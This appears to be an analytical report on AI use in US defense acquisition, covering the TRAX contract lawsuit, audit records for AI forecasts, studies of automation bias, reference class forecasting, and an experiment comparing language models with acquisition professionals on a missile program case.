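TRAX lost a contract of about $450 million for support services at White Sands Missile Range, although its bid was $29.4 million lower than the winner's, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026). TRAX protested to GAO, which agreed that the Army had wrongly marked down the company's proposal on one point but called the error harmless. TRAX then sued, claiming that the mistake looked like "a classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board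 had checked, according to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026).

The government first told the US Court of Federal Claims that the board had seen only one AI report and had found it unusable. According to National Law Review's *Government Use of AI to Evaluate Proposals Comes Under Scrutiny*, it later emerged that an Army analyst had been testing an AI platform, FAST TRACK, on three real proposals in the competition, and that the other two reports had gone to the contracting officer and two board members. The court ruled that all three reports belonged in the record because officials had considered them, whether or not they had relied on them.

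Several passages in the Army's evaluation of a third bidder matched the AI report almost sentence for sentence. But the evaluations of TRAX and the winner had little overlap with the AI reports, and TRAX could not trace any error to the AI, so TRAX lost the case. The court held that "more is needed" to establish improper reliance, according to National Law Review's *The AI Paper Trail*. The September 2026 ruling required less of the Army than a procurement lawyer had predicted a month earlier, when the lawyer told Federal News Network that agencies would now have to prove a human had meaningfully reviewed any AI output.

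In this case, the duty to explain and the risk of sanction fell on different parties. The Army had to disclose its AI reports, but it kept its contract award. Lyskawa (2026), in *Gov't Attys Could Face Sanctions Over AI Use Omissions*, reports that the judge ordered four government attorneys to explain why they should not be sanctioned for misstatements about the Army's use of AI.

In an earlier protest, Salient CRGT alleged that a defense agency had used AI instead of its own evaluators. GAO treated the claim as abandoned in January 2026, seemingly because the company lacked information to support it, according to Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* (2026). Washington Technology's *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026) points out that if evaluators use AI without disclosing it, a protester may have no record to find.

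A machine forecast behind a milestone decision would be even harder to challenge than one behind a contract award. Losing bidders have money at stake and a right to protest an award, and the court takes their complaints seriously even when AI plays no part. *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* (Perry, 2026) describes how the court blocked another Army order in January 2026 because the evaluation lacked enough explanation. A decision to let the aircraft enter full design usually has no losing bidder, so it gets scrutiny only if an auditor or a congressional committee chooses to review it.

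### A record of the forecast and the decision

An auditor in 2032 would need to find out what the model produced in 2026 and what people did with it. Six entries would cover most of this.

| Entry | Example for the battery | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model's exact name, version and settings | Whether another version gives a different answer |
| Inputs | The question and every document the software retrieved | How much of the evidence came from the supplier |
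| Forecast | 70% chance of TRL 6 by October 2029 | Whether the probability survived into the schedule |
| Reviewer's own estimate | 55%, written down before seeing the model's answer | Whether the reviewer moved toward the machine |
| Reason for acceptance or override | Accepted at 70% after a successful cell test | Whether the test took place and supports the number |
| Outcome | TRL 6 in 2032 | Brier scores of 0.49 for the model and 0.30 for the reviewer |

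One outcome can't establish that the reviewer was the better forecaster, but a few hundred such records might.

Parts of this record already appear in proposals for contract evaluations. Roe and Turnipseed (2026), in *Keeping Humans in Command*, want agencies to save each version of an AI output, link it to its sources, and log whether the reviewer accepted, modified or rejected it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a longer chain, "decision–action lineage", from the source data to the effects of the decision. Recording those effects is more important for a forecast than for a bid evaluation, because a forecast's accuracy depends on an event years away.

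Tillipman warns that AI tools can fill a file with detailed narratives and ratings that nobody in the agency can defend. If the analyst asks the language model to write the reason for accepting its own forecast, the entry will probably read well but provide no evidence of human judgment.

### How the record breaks

Vendors control much of the information an auditor would want. Commercial licenses often restrict access to training data, model documentation and internal logs, and Tillipman finds that agencies rarely press for more. Another article on the same Yale legal blog, Notice & Comment, argues that the US rules for buying commercial products are poorly suited to making vendors disclose this information, although it is about AI used to write regulations.

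Roe and Turnipseed think agencies can manage without full access to a proprietary model. They would use the contract to require logs, disclosure of the model version, and government approval before any change that could materially affect the output. Those terms should establish what officials relied on, though not why the model produced 70%, and they don't guarantee that the model will still be running in 2032. An office would do better to test several wordings of the question in 2026 and save the answers than to count on rerunning the model later.

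A contract dispute can also make a supplier unavailable. In early 2026 the Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic disputed contract terms, and in late March a federal court blocked the department's punitive measures as unlawful, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). That dispute was about buying AI products, but a similar one could leave an acquisition office without the model behind its forecasts.

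Classification can also limit who is able to check a forecast. If the analyst gave the model secret intelligence about a rival's battery, only people with the right clearance could read the inputs. GAO might get access, but outside researchers would not, and offices would find it harder to pool their results.

Even a complete record needs someone who understands it. If the aircraft takes 12 years to deliver and each program manager stays for three, it will have four managers. The manager in 2032 would have to explain a date that someone else accepted two postings earlier, which puts that manager in a moral crumple zone too. Roe and Turnipseed also worry that staff who always start from AI drafts may never learn to spot an unrealistic assumption. A program could reduce the problem by making each new manager review the battery forecast on arrival, record a fresh estimate and sign for it, so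 that the 2032 manager would have had a chance to change the date before having to answer for it.

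## Why do reviewers trust a machine forecast too much or too little?

A new program manager who has to sign for the battery forecast must decide how far to believe it. How much trust is right depends on how accurate the model is and how accurate the manager is. Suppose the model gives 70% and the manager, working alone, would have said 50%. If the model's forecasts are typically off by 15 percentage points, the manager's are off by 20, and the two sets of errors are unrelated, the best blend gives the model a weight of

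(1/15²) / (1/15² + 1/20²) = 0.64

The blended forecast is then about 63%. A manager has trusted the model too much if they sign off on 70%, and too little if they stay at 50%. Given the earlier threshold of 67% for committing, a manager at 70% would commit and one at 50% would not.

Acquisition offices rarely know how large the model's errors or the reviewer's errors are. The reviewer therefore has to rely on other cues, such as how the model's recent forecasts turned out, how well the memo reads, or whether the answer is welcome, and each can mislead differently.

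### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) calls commission and omission. An error of commission is following a wrong output, as when a manager keeps the 70% after reading that the battery's supplier has gone bankrupt. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no warning, as when a manager never asks about the supplier because the model's summary didn't mention it.

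In one example from office work, a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. It wasn't an AI system. Officials accepted its figures even though they implied that hundreds of sub-postmasters had turned to theft and fraud. Nobody had to decide in seconds, so having time to think does not by itself prevent over-trust. But we can't infer from one notorious case how often officials over-trust their systems.

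At the screening stage of technology forecasting, errors of omission (missing something the model did not flag) may be a bigger problem than errors of commission (following a wrong recommendation). Nothing prompts an analyst to look at battery projects that a model has filtered out. ARBITER's score of zero for quantum computing could have led reviewers to overlook the field. Omissions are also harder to study, because researchers have to notice what a person did not do. The defense experiments described below measured only errors of commission.

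### Complacency after a run of correct outputs

People tend to check a system less once it has worked well for a while. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot and wrote that he had become "so comfortable" with it that he drove past exits while busy with emails and calls.

More accurate tools can make overtrust worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Seeing an aid fail helps somewhat. *Assessing DoD Confidence and Bias in AI/LLM Authored Evaluation Factors* (Hedgepeth and Tagatac, 2023) describes a 2008 simulation by Bahner and colleagues in which most of the 24 students did not double-check an automated aid. Students who had already seen it fail checked more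 of its output, but not all of it.

Checking a tool less after a run of correct outputs is partly reasonable, since most checks of a reliable tool find nothing. But reviewers can relax too much. After 30 correct outputs in a row, a reviewer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 10%.

A reviewer of ten-year forecasts will not see 30 of them come true in a row, so complacency would have to come from other experience. An analyst who has watched a language model shorten memos correctly for months may start to trust the dates it forecasts, even though its work on memos is not evidence that those dates are accurate. Reviewers may also carry over trust from an earlier model. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita mention a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other systems that could be less capable. The same might happen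 when an acquisition office replaces its forecasting model. Both possibilities are inferences, because the driving and simulation studies did not involve forecasts.

### Anchoring on the machine's number

Anchoring is the tendency to keep later estimates close to the first number seen. A reviewer who reads "70%" before thinking about the battery may start from 70 and adjust only until the number seems defensible. A reviewer who would have said 45% without seeing the forecast might end up at 60%. The file would show a ten-point override, which an auditor could easily mistake for independent judgment.

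An office could measure how much a machine forecast shifts reviewers' estimates by giving two groups the same evidence with different forecasts. Suppose the group that sees 70% gives an average estimate of 64%, and the group that sees 40% gives 49%. The 30-point difference between the forecasts has produced a 15-point difference between the estimates, or half as much. Not all of that shift would be bias, because a good model's forecast contains information and should move people. But if the office had made up both forecasts and the reviewers had no reason to believe them, any shift would be an error.

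Anchoring is a plausible risk in acquisition because a machine forecast usually reaches the reviewer as a probability or a date, but this is still an inference. The aircraft experiments described below could not have detected anchoring, because the machine's advice was "friendly" or "enemy" and gave people no number to anchor on.

### Deference to fluent text

People often judge a document they can't check by how well it reads. That works tolerably with human authors, because someone who writes clearly about battery chemistry has often studied it, but it works badly with language models, which can write as smoothly about a technology with five years of data as about one with fifty. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note that current AI errors are often plausible but false output instead of obvious failures.

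The one survey of acquisition staff cited here found the opposite of deference. Hedgepeth and Tagatac, two Air Force officers at the Naval Postgraduate School, surveyed 24 Air Force civilian contracting staff in an executive course at George Mason University about evaluation factors, the criteria an agency uses to score competing bids. All 24 read the requirements for maintaining fuel systems at two bases in Spain. Eleven then read the human-written criteria from the real solicitation, and 13 read criteria from ChatGPT 3.5. Participants rated the criteria from 1 to 7 before learning whether a person or ChatGPT had written them.

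| Statement rated | Human-written | ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The criteria are clear | 4.45 | 2.92 |
| They represent the requirements | 4.30 | 2.77 |
| They would allow a best-value decision | 3.55 | 2.38 |
| I am confident in them | 3.45 | 2.15 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The researchers then told participants that either a human or an AI had written the criteria, which was false for about half the group, and asked for new ratings. Average confidence rose from 2.46 to 2.77 among those told it was a human and fell from 3.09 to 2.73 among those told it was an AI. Neither change was significant, and 19 of the 24 people kept the same confidence rating.

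The AI text therefore received low ratings mainly because of its content. Readers complained that it was too broad and not clearly tied to the requirements. They may simply have recognized a poor draft, which would not be algorithm aversion. There is only weak evidence that they marked it down because an AI wrote it.

The survey task was very different from reviewing a ten-year technology forecast. Contracting staff know what good evaluation factors look like, and they could compare them with the requirements. A reviewer of the battery forecast may know little about batteries and has no answer to compare it with. The result also depends on one old model and one person's prompts. Nineteen students and faculty at the Naval Postgraduate School took a similar survey, but their answers differed so much that the researchers did not combine the two groups.

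### Selective adherence

Selective adherence means following advice that fits one's existing beliefs and discounting advice that doesn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for it in three experiments with 2,854 participants in the Netherlands. They found no general tendency to defer automatically to algorithms, since participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

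The selective pattern did not appear in the third experiment, whose participants were civil servants. The experiment took place soon after a Dutch scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits, which may have made the officials unusually careful. The experiments measured prejudice about people, so applying their results to hopes about a battery is an extrapolation.

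Reviewers may trust a forecast too much or too little because their program office usually has a preferred answer. A manager who hopes to pass Milestone B might accept a forecast of 70% at once but question the prompt if the forecast is 40%. Each question could be fair, but asking them only when the forecast is unwelcome biases the review.

A manager can easily get a favorable forecast from a language model by asking repeatedly, because its answers vary from run to run. Suppose a single run has a 30% chance of giving a forecast above the 67% threshold. A manager who asks up to three times, stopping at the first such forecast, has a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of getting one. If the file contains only the last answer, the decision authority will see what looks like independent support for the manager's view. If it took three runs to get that answer, the manager trusted the model too little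 on the first two and too much on the third.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

The largest defense experiment on trust in AI advice used an aircraft identification task, not an acquisition decision. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom, to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. Participants learned a few distinguishing features and did five practice rounds with feedback. They then judged ten partly or fully obscured aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

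After each answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it was right. They also varied whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

The researchers estimated how often people switched answers after AI advice, depending on their background in AI. People with a little background switched most.

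| Background in AI | Switching at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, such as reading about AI in the news | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, from a two-question quiz | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience of programming or using AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, over-trust among those who know a little, and better judgment among those who know a lot. The figures only partly support that reading, because they include every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. The evidence on people who know a lot is also limited, since only 25 of about 9,000 respondents got both quiz questions fully right.

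Many participants also had good reason to take advice. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart loses little by listening to an adviser of unknown quality. People who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, while those who got every round right switched 18% of the time.

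Participants switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human analyst, so they did not favor machines in general. When the adviser was still in testing, however, they preferred the AI to the human. The description of the AI's testing made little difference to people who started with below-average trust in AI. If forecast reviewers behave the same way, a good test record will reassure officials who are already open to the model but have little effect on skeptics.

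### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had some university education. They planned to count errors only in the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer against a guide.

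Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. Among trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets also responded more to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched their answers in 8.5% of cases when it was well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public sample switched about equally often in both.

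The cadets were less likely than the public to follow a bad recommendation, but no more likely to follow a good one. The study classed 44.4% of their trials as algorithm aversion, compared with 45.1% for the public, a difference well within chance. An acquisition office that trains reviewers to be skeptical can't assume that they will also accept sound forecasts.

The 44–45% figures may be too high. The researchers describe counting only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but the totals, 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for the public, are close to the numbers expected for all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 = 519, and 702 × 5 × 0.45 = 1,580). If the count includes rounds in which the person and the AI already agreed, someone who kept a correct answer would appear to have rejected correct advice. The researchers also caution that people may keep an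 answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* credits training, but the study did not assign anyone to training at random. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 236 volunteered. They were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, although adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap. They also answered in 2025, and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

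The aircraft experiments and the contracting survey differ from the review of a technology forecast in ways that limit how far their findings apply to it.

| | Aircraft experiments | Contracting survey | Ten-year battery forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to judge | 7 or 10 seconds for the first answer | One classroom session | Weeks or months |
| Machine output | Friendly or enemy | Criteria for scoring bids | A probability and a date |
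| Available check | A guide to three features of the aircraft | The written requirements | Test results and past projects |
| When the answer is known | Already known to the researchers | No single right answer | Up to ten years later |
| Reviewer's stake | None, or a few bonus points for taking part | None | The program, and perhaps a career |

The aircraft results are evidence that people's trust in AI depends on their own skill and their knowledge of AI, and that over-trust and under-trust can vary separately. The percentages can't be assumed to hold in program offices.

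### What acquisition adds

Acquisition reviewers don't face the most obvious pressure of combat, having only seconds to decide. The extra time should prevent some hasty errors, but it does little to help them judge whether a long-range forecast is sound.

Acquisition has its own pressures, but none of the studies here measured how they affect people who review forecasts. The explanations below are inferences from how acquisition works, with some support from measurements from other tasks.

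**Slow feedback** makes it hard to correct either kind of mistake. Bahner's students became more careful after seeing the aid fail, but a reviewer of three-year forecasts has to wait three years to see the first failure. That failure can then lower trust too much. Horowitz and Kahn cite research finding that people distrust a system more after it fails, even if it is normally very reliable. If a perfectly calibrated model gives each of three independent batteries a 70% chance of being on time, there is a 66% chance that at least one will be late. A reviewer who treats a late battery as proof of a bad model will probably lose faith in a good one by the third result.

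**Pressure to pass the next milestone** gives the program office a reason to welcome a high forecast and resist a low one. Selective adherence seems most likely under this pressure. The pressure adds to any optimism planners already have about their own programs, and it grows as the review approaches, because a serious doubt raised in the final week could delay the whole program. Officials who want to cancel the program have the opposite incentive and may be too quick to believe a low forecast, such as 40%.

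**Thin technical expertise** is the cause with the best experimental support, though only from the aircraft task, where the people who did worst in practice relied most on the AI. A portfolio acquisition executive may know contracts and budgets well but be unable to judge whether a new cell chemistry will survive repeated charging. The contracting staff in the Naval Postgraduate School survey spotted weak AI text in their own field, but that is little evidence of how they would have judged a page on electrochemistry. A battery engineer might make the opposite mistake and dismiss a sound forecast because of one clumsy sentence about electrolytes.

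**Heavy workload** leaves less time for each check. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita list workload, time limits and stress among the conditions that can worsen or reduce automation bias, but do not measure them. If an analyst receives 40 forecasts a month and each takes half a day to check, checking them all would take 20 working days, which is the whole month. The analyst has to choose which to check and will probably pick those that look odd, so a wrong forecast that looks normal would go unchecked. An overworked analyst could also ignore the tool if reading its output takes longer than making a rough guess.

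**Fear of blame** may lead reviewers to leave the machine's forecast unchanged. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. Changing 70% to 50% is an action attributable to the reviewer, while leaving it at 70% can feel like doing nothing. If the aircraft program then misses a good opportunity because of the override, the reviewer is easy to blame, whereas a reviewer who accepted a bad 70% forecast can point to the model. In an office where senior officials dislike AI, however, the reviewer could have to justify accepting the model's forecast.

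An official can also use a forecast to **justify a choice already made**. Suppose the PAE has privately decided to commit to the battery because a rival service is about to field something similar. If the model gives a forecast of 70%, the PAE may cite it as an impartial-looking reason without believing it. The PAE would have committed at 40% too, so this is not automation bias, although it looks the same from outside. Teaching this official about the model's error rate would not change the decision. An auditor would need to know when the PAE made the choice and whether any forecast could have changed it, and a file that records only the 70% and a signature does not show either.

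## Can a machine forecast correct a program office's optimism?

A forecast might help a program manager who is sincerely too optimistic, but it will not change the mind of an official who has already decided. Mortlock and Dew (2021) studied three US acquisition programs (the Joint Common Missile, the Enhanced Combat Helmet and an Army infantry combat vehicle) and concluded that four biases had affected how officials managed them.

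The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take because the planner focuses on the plan and ignores how similar projects went. Last explains that drawing up a detailed plan makes this worse by giving managers a feeling of control. Over-optimism is a more general confidence that the team will overcome whatever goes wrong. Difficulty making trade-offs leads a program to pursue every requirement at once. The missile program, for instance, tried to equip four kinds of aircraft together instead of deciding which should come first. Recency bias is the tendency to give too much weight to the latest events, such as one good battery test in the week before a review.

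Mortlock and Dew wrote case histories of programs whose outcomes they already knew. They had no unbiased plans for comparison, so they could not measure how much of the trouble the biases caused. Incentives might produce the same pattern. GAO found in 2015 that program managers had reason to propose strategies that would pass the next milestone, even if nobody could carry them out. A better forecast can correct an honest mistake, but a manager who already knows that three years is too short will look for a way around the forecast.

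### Starting from the record of past projects

The usual remedy for the planning fallacy is reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects records of similar past projects, works out how their outcomes compared with their plans, and uses the difference to adjust the estimates in the new plan.

Suppose the program office expects the battery pack to reach TRL 6 in 36 months. A forecaster finds ten earlier power-system projects and divides each one's actual duration by its planned duration. In order, the ratios are 0.95, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.6. Half of the projects finished within 1.3 times their planned duration, so the median forecast (P50) for the battery is 1.3 × 36, or about 47 months. Eight of the ten finished within 1.7 times, so a planner who wants an 80% chance of meeting the date should allow about 61 months (P80).

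Only two of the ten projects finished on time, which suggests a 20% chance that the battery will be ready within 36 months. The model's forecast was 70%. Ten projects are a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%, but that whole range is below 70%.

The battery project might still be more likely than the average project to finish on time. A 20% chance equals odds of 1 to 4. If a successful cell test is three times as common among projects that finish on time as among those that finish late, a success raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. Reaching 70% would take evidence about nine times as common among on-time projects as among late ones, and a reviewer can ask the program office what that evidence is.

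The choice of class can make the forecast optimistic again. If the office argues that the three slowest projects were special cases and drops them, the cautious date moves from 61 months to about 50. Ordinary estimating by analogy is even more vulnerable, because the estimator usually picks only one or a few comparable programs. If the battery's chemistry is truly new, it may be unclear which past projects belong in the class.

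The best-known evidence for the method comes from the United Kingdom, which began requiring it for major infrastructure projects in 2003. *Enhancing Decision Accuracy in DoD Acquisition* (Ellis, 2026), a Naval Postgraduate School study, cites research by Park (2021) reporting that average cost overruns then fell from 38% to 5%. But smaller overruns don't necessarily mean lower costs. A project that costs $138 million is 38% over a budget of $100 million, but only about 5% over a budget of $131 million.

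Ellis nevertheless suggests possible savings of about $170 billion a year, calculated by applying the 17% by which US projects missed a budget target to a portfolio of more than $1 trillion. Those savings do not follow, because a realistic budget doesn't make a missile cheaper to build, although it does help officials choose between programs and decide when to fund a fallback.

### A proposal to automate the method

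The Defense Department has not formally adopted reference class forecasting. Ellis says this is mainly because finding comparable programs in scattered records takes a lot of work. A single report on a major program can exceed 1,000 pages.

The proposed software would read the records of about 400 past major programs and turn each into roughly 150 features, such as the contract type, the TRL of key technologies at Milestone B, and repeated mentions of supply problems. A clustering algorithm would then group similar programs into classes of 20 to 30. A second model would predict the new program's cost and delay, and the software would combine that prediction with the record of the program's class. It would run 10,000 simulations to produce P50 and P80 figures. It would also estimate the chance that a technology will reach TRL 7 in time, for example "70% chance within 24 months".

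Such a system could fill a gap, since Ellis, citing GAO, reports that fewer than 15% of the independent technical risk assessments reviewed between 2018 and 2023 used probabilistic modeling. Automation would also make it harder for a program office to choose flattering comparisons, although whoever selects the features and the size of the classes would still influence the result. In a class of 25 programs, only five lie above the P80 figure, so adding or removing one or two programs could change that figure noticeably.

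Nobody has built and tested the full system, so support for the proposal comes from prior literature and simulated analysis. Ellis uses four programs as examples, but created the illustrative P50 and P80 figures when the programs' cost growth was already known.

| Program | Original estimate ($ billion) | Final or latest cost | Illustrative P50 | Illustrative P80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 fighter | 233 | 485 | 410 | 460 |
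| Littoral Combat Ship | 14 | 31 | 25 | 29 |
| Ford-class carrier, first ship | 10.5 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Joint Light Tactical Vehicle | 28 | 30 | 29 | 31 |

The illustrative figures are much closer to the final costs than the original estimates were, which is to be expected because they were written afterwards. Yet three of the four programs cost more than their P80 figure, which should happen to only one program in five. If the forecasts were calibrated and the programs independent, the chance of three or more such misses would be about 3%. Ellis chose programs partly for their documented forecasting problems, so this isn't a fair test of the method, and it doesn't show that the method works. Ellis also describes the F-35's cost as falling inside the forecast band, but $485 billion is above the band's upper limit of $460 billion.

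Ellis then sets aside ten programs as a holdout group but computes no forecasts for them. One of them, the B-52 bomber's radar program, illustrates a problem with automating the method. Its unit cost had risen 0.3% against its current baseline but 18% against its original one, so software that used the current baseline would count it as almost exactly on budget. If many programs in a class had revised their baselines, the resulting forecast would be optimistic too.

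Despite these problems, the proposal has one clear advantage in that its forecasts would draw on the outcomes of other programs. A language model given only the program's own planning papers receives mostly the program office's view.

### The Joint Common Missile experiment

Last tested language models on such papers. The case is the Joint Common Missile, an Army and Navy weapon for three kinds of helicopter and one fighter jet. It needed a seeker that could find targets in three ways, a warhead for several types of target, and a motor that worked on every aircraft. The case is set about six months before Milestone B, with all critical technologies at TRL 6 and a medium-high risk of integration problems.

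The program office estimated that development would take 48 months and that each missile would cost $108,000 to $120,000. The independent estimate was 72 to 144 months and $153,000 per missile. Respondents chose whether to develop the whole missile in a single step or in two or three increments, with some features left for later. They also chose a schedule, a cost and the features for each increment, and picked reasons from a list.

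In reality, the department approved a single-step plan in 2004 and canceled the program six months after Milestone B. The successor, the Joint Air-to-Ground Missile, was developed in increments. Its first version used a simpler two-mode seeker and an existing warhead and motor, and was intended for only two of the four aircraft.

Mortlock (2020) had given the case to 31 acquisition professionals from the Army, Navy and Air Force who were studying at the Naval Postgraduate School. Last gave the same written material to two versions each of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and to two open models, Mistral Small 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each model answered 30 times, with no memory of earlier runs. Last prompted the models to act as the missile's program manager, use only the supplied data and treat the outcome as unknown.

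| Group | Single step | Two increments | Three increments | Diversity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 professionals | 22.6% | 41.9% | 35.5% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 30 runs | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.88 |
| Each of the other seven models, 30 runs | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| All 240 AI runs | 96.3% | 3.8% | 0% | 0.23 |

The last column is Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a group's answers are spread:

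*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that went to option *i*. It is zero when everyone gives the same answer and 1.585 when three options get equal shares. The professionals were close to the maximum.

Seven models chose the single step, the 48-month schedule and the program office's cost in all 210 of their runs. They almost never selected either of the two listed reasons that mentioned the independent estimate. They rated most inputs "significantly important" but usually rated the risk assessment only "moderately important". A reviewer would have received a consistent case for the office's plan that left out the independent estimate, the figure most damaging to it, even though the law requires the decision authority to consider one.

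Extra reasoning made no difference to the choice of strategy. The "thinking" versions of ChatGPT and Gemini chose the single step every time, as did Claude Opus 4.6. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company as Opus, chose the single step in 21 runs and an incremental strategy in nine. It used the independent schedule in 15 of the single-step runs. In all nine incremental runs it postponed the fighter jet, and in eight it began with a two-mode seeker, as the successor program did. An acquisition office therefore can't use a model's developer or how much the model reasons to predict how it will treat an independent estimate.

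### What the bias rates measure

Last also converted the answers into rates for five biases. Confirmation bias here means selecting only reasons that support one's own plan.

| Bias | Professionals | AI runs |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism bias | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| Anchoring | 41.9% | 91.3% |
| Planning fallacy | 38.7% | 87.5% |
| Difficulty making trade-offs | 54.8% | 96.3% |
| Confirmation bias | 32.3% | 87.5% |

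These labels describe patterns in the models' answers. The models have no careers to protect, and Last does not claim that they share human psychology. The suggested explanation is that their answers followed whichever view had more data points supporting it. The requirements, the draft baseline and the funding plan all supported 48 months, while only the independent estimate and the risk ratings contradicted it. If this is right, designers could instruct a tool to display the gap between the two estimates instead of resolving it.

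The explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment never varied the number or order of the documents. The models may have favored the office's figures because the prompt gave them the role of program manager. They may also have kept every feature because the approved requirements demanded it. Whatever the cause, seven models disregarded an outside view that was already in the prompt, since the independent estimate drew on similar past programs. Adding a reference class forecast to the same documents might not change their answers.

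The percentages for the professionals are much less reliable than the table suggests. Last had only group totals for them, and most of the bias definitions require a combination of answers from the same person. Anchoring, for example, means choosing both the office's schedule and its cost. One table in the study implies that 13 professionals chose the schedule and 17 chose the cost, so the number who chose both could be anywhere from zero to 13. That table also puts the share who chose the 48-month schedule at 42%, but elsewhere the study puts it at 56.7%.

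The trade-off rates seem to compare different behaviors. The 54.8% for professionals matches the share who relaxed cost, schedule and performance all at once, while the 96.3% for the models matches the share of runs that chose the single step. The models' optimism rate is also too high. The definition requires the 48-month schedule, which the models chose in 219 runs, but the table counts 231 runs as optimistic. The corrected rate is at most 91.3%, which is still very high.

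A single rater coded all the AI answers from the boxes the models had selected. Last argues that this left no room for interpretation, but when the rater rescored 24 runs three weeks later, the two sets of scores agreed only 89.2% of the time. That is rather poor agreement for reading checkboxes, although it would be good if the scoring required judgment.

Last also scored the quality of the answers on a scale from 5 to 15. The professionals scored an estimated 10.3, the seven uniform models 7.3 and Sonnet 11.5. Since the scoring rewarded answers that took account of the independent estimate, these results largely repeat the earlier finding. The models' raw choices are the strongest evidence in the study because they don't depend on this coding.

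### Was the comparison fair?

Just before the survey, the professionals had discussed the benefits of incremental development, while the models received only the written case. That discussion could account for part of the gap between the 77.4% of professionals and the 3.8% of AI runs that chose incremental development. A simple follow-up could test this by giving the models a summary of the discussion, or by surveying professionals who had not taken part in it.

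The 240 runs also provide less evidence than 240 independent opinions would, because thirty identical answers from one model show only that it is consistent. If each model counts as one respondent with its most common answer, the comparison is eight out of eight against seven out of 31. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives about a 1 in 10,000 chance of so large a gap if models and professionals had the same underlying preference. Counting each of the five companies once raises the chance to about 1 in 500. The difference is unlikely to be luck, but it comes from one case and one prompt, and another program or a reworded question might give a different result.

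It is less clear that the professionals gave the right answer. Last's abstract describes their incremental choices as matching the successful successor, but the main text reports that none of the 31 proposed a plan like it. Their choices matched the successor's direction but not its details. They also used the risk data unevenly. Among those who chose increments, 71% postponed the seeker and 63% postponed the warhead, although the case rated the warhead riskier.

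The department canceled the missile so early that nobody learned whether development would have taken 48 months or 144. The cancellation is a reason to doubt the single-step plan, but it does not prove that the independent estimate was accurate.

No person reviewed the models' answers in this experiment, so it measured what reviewers would have to deal with but not how well they would handle it. Last's list of subjects for future research includes joint human-AI teams and the conditions under which people accept or reject AI recommendations.

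### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Suppose a decision authority thinks the single-step plan has a 50% chance of being sound, and knows that each of eight models is right about such plans 70% of the time. If all eight endorsed the plan and their errors were independent, the chance that it was sound would rise to 99.9%. If all eight were bound to give the same answer because they weighed the same documents in the same way, their agreement would be no more informative than one model's answer, and the chance would rise only to 70%.

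The missile experiment looks much more like the second situation. Every model received the same papers, which were mostly favorable to the program office. All 210 runs, across seven models from five companies, gave the same answer, which was the plan the department had approved and then canceled. Another thousand runs would have made the result look more certain without adding any information about the missile.

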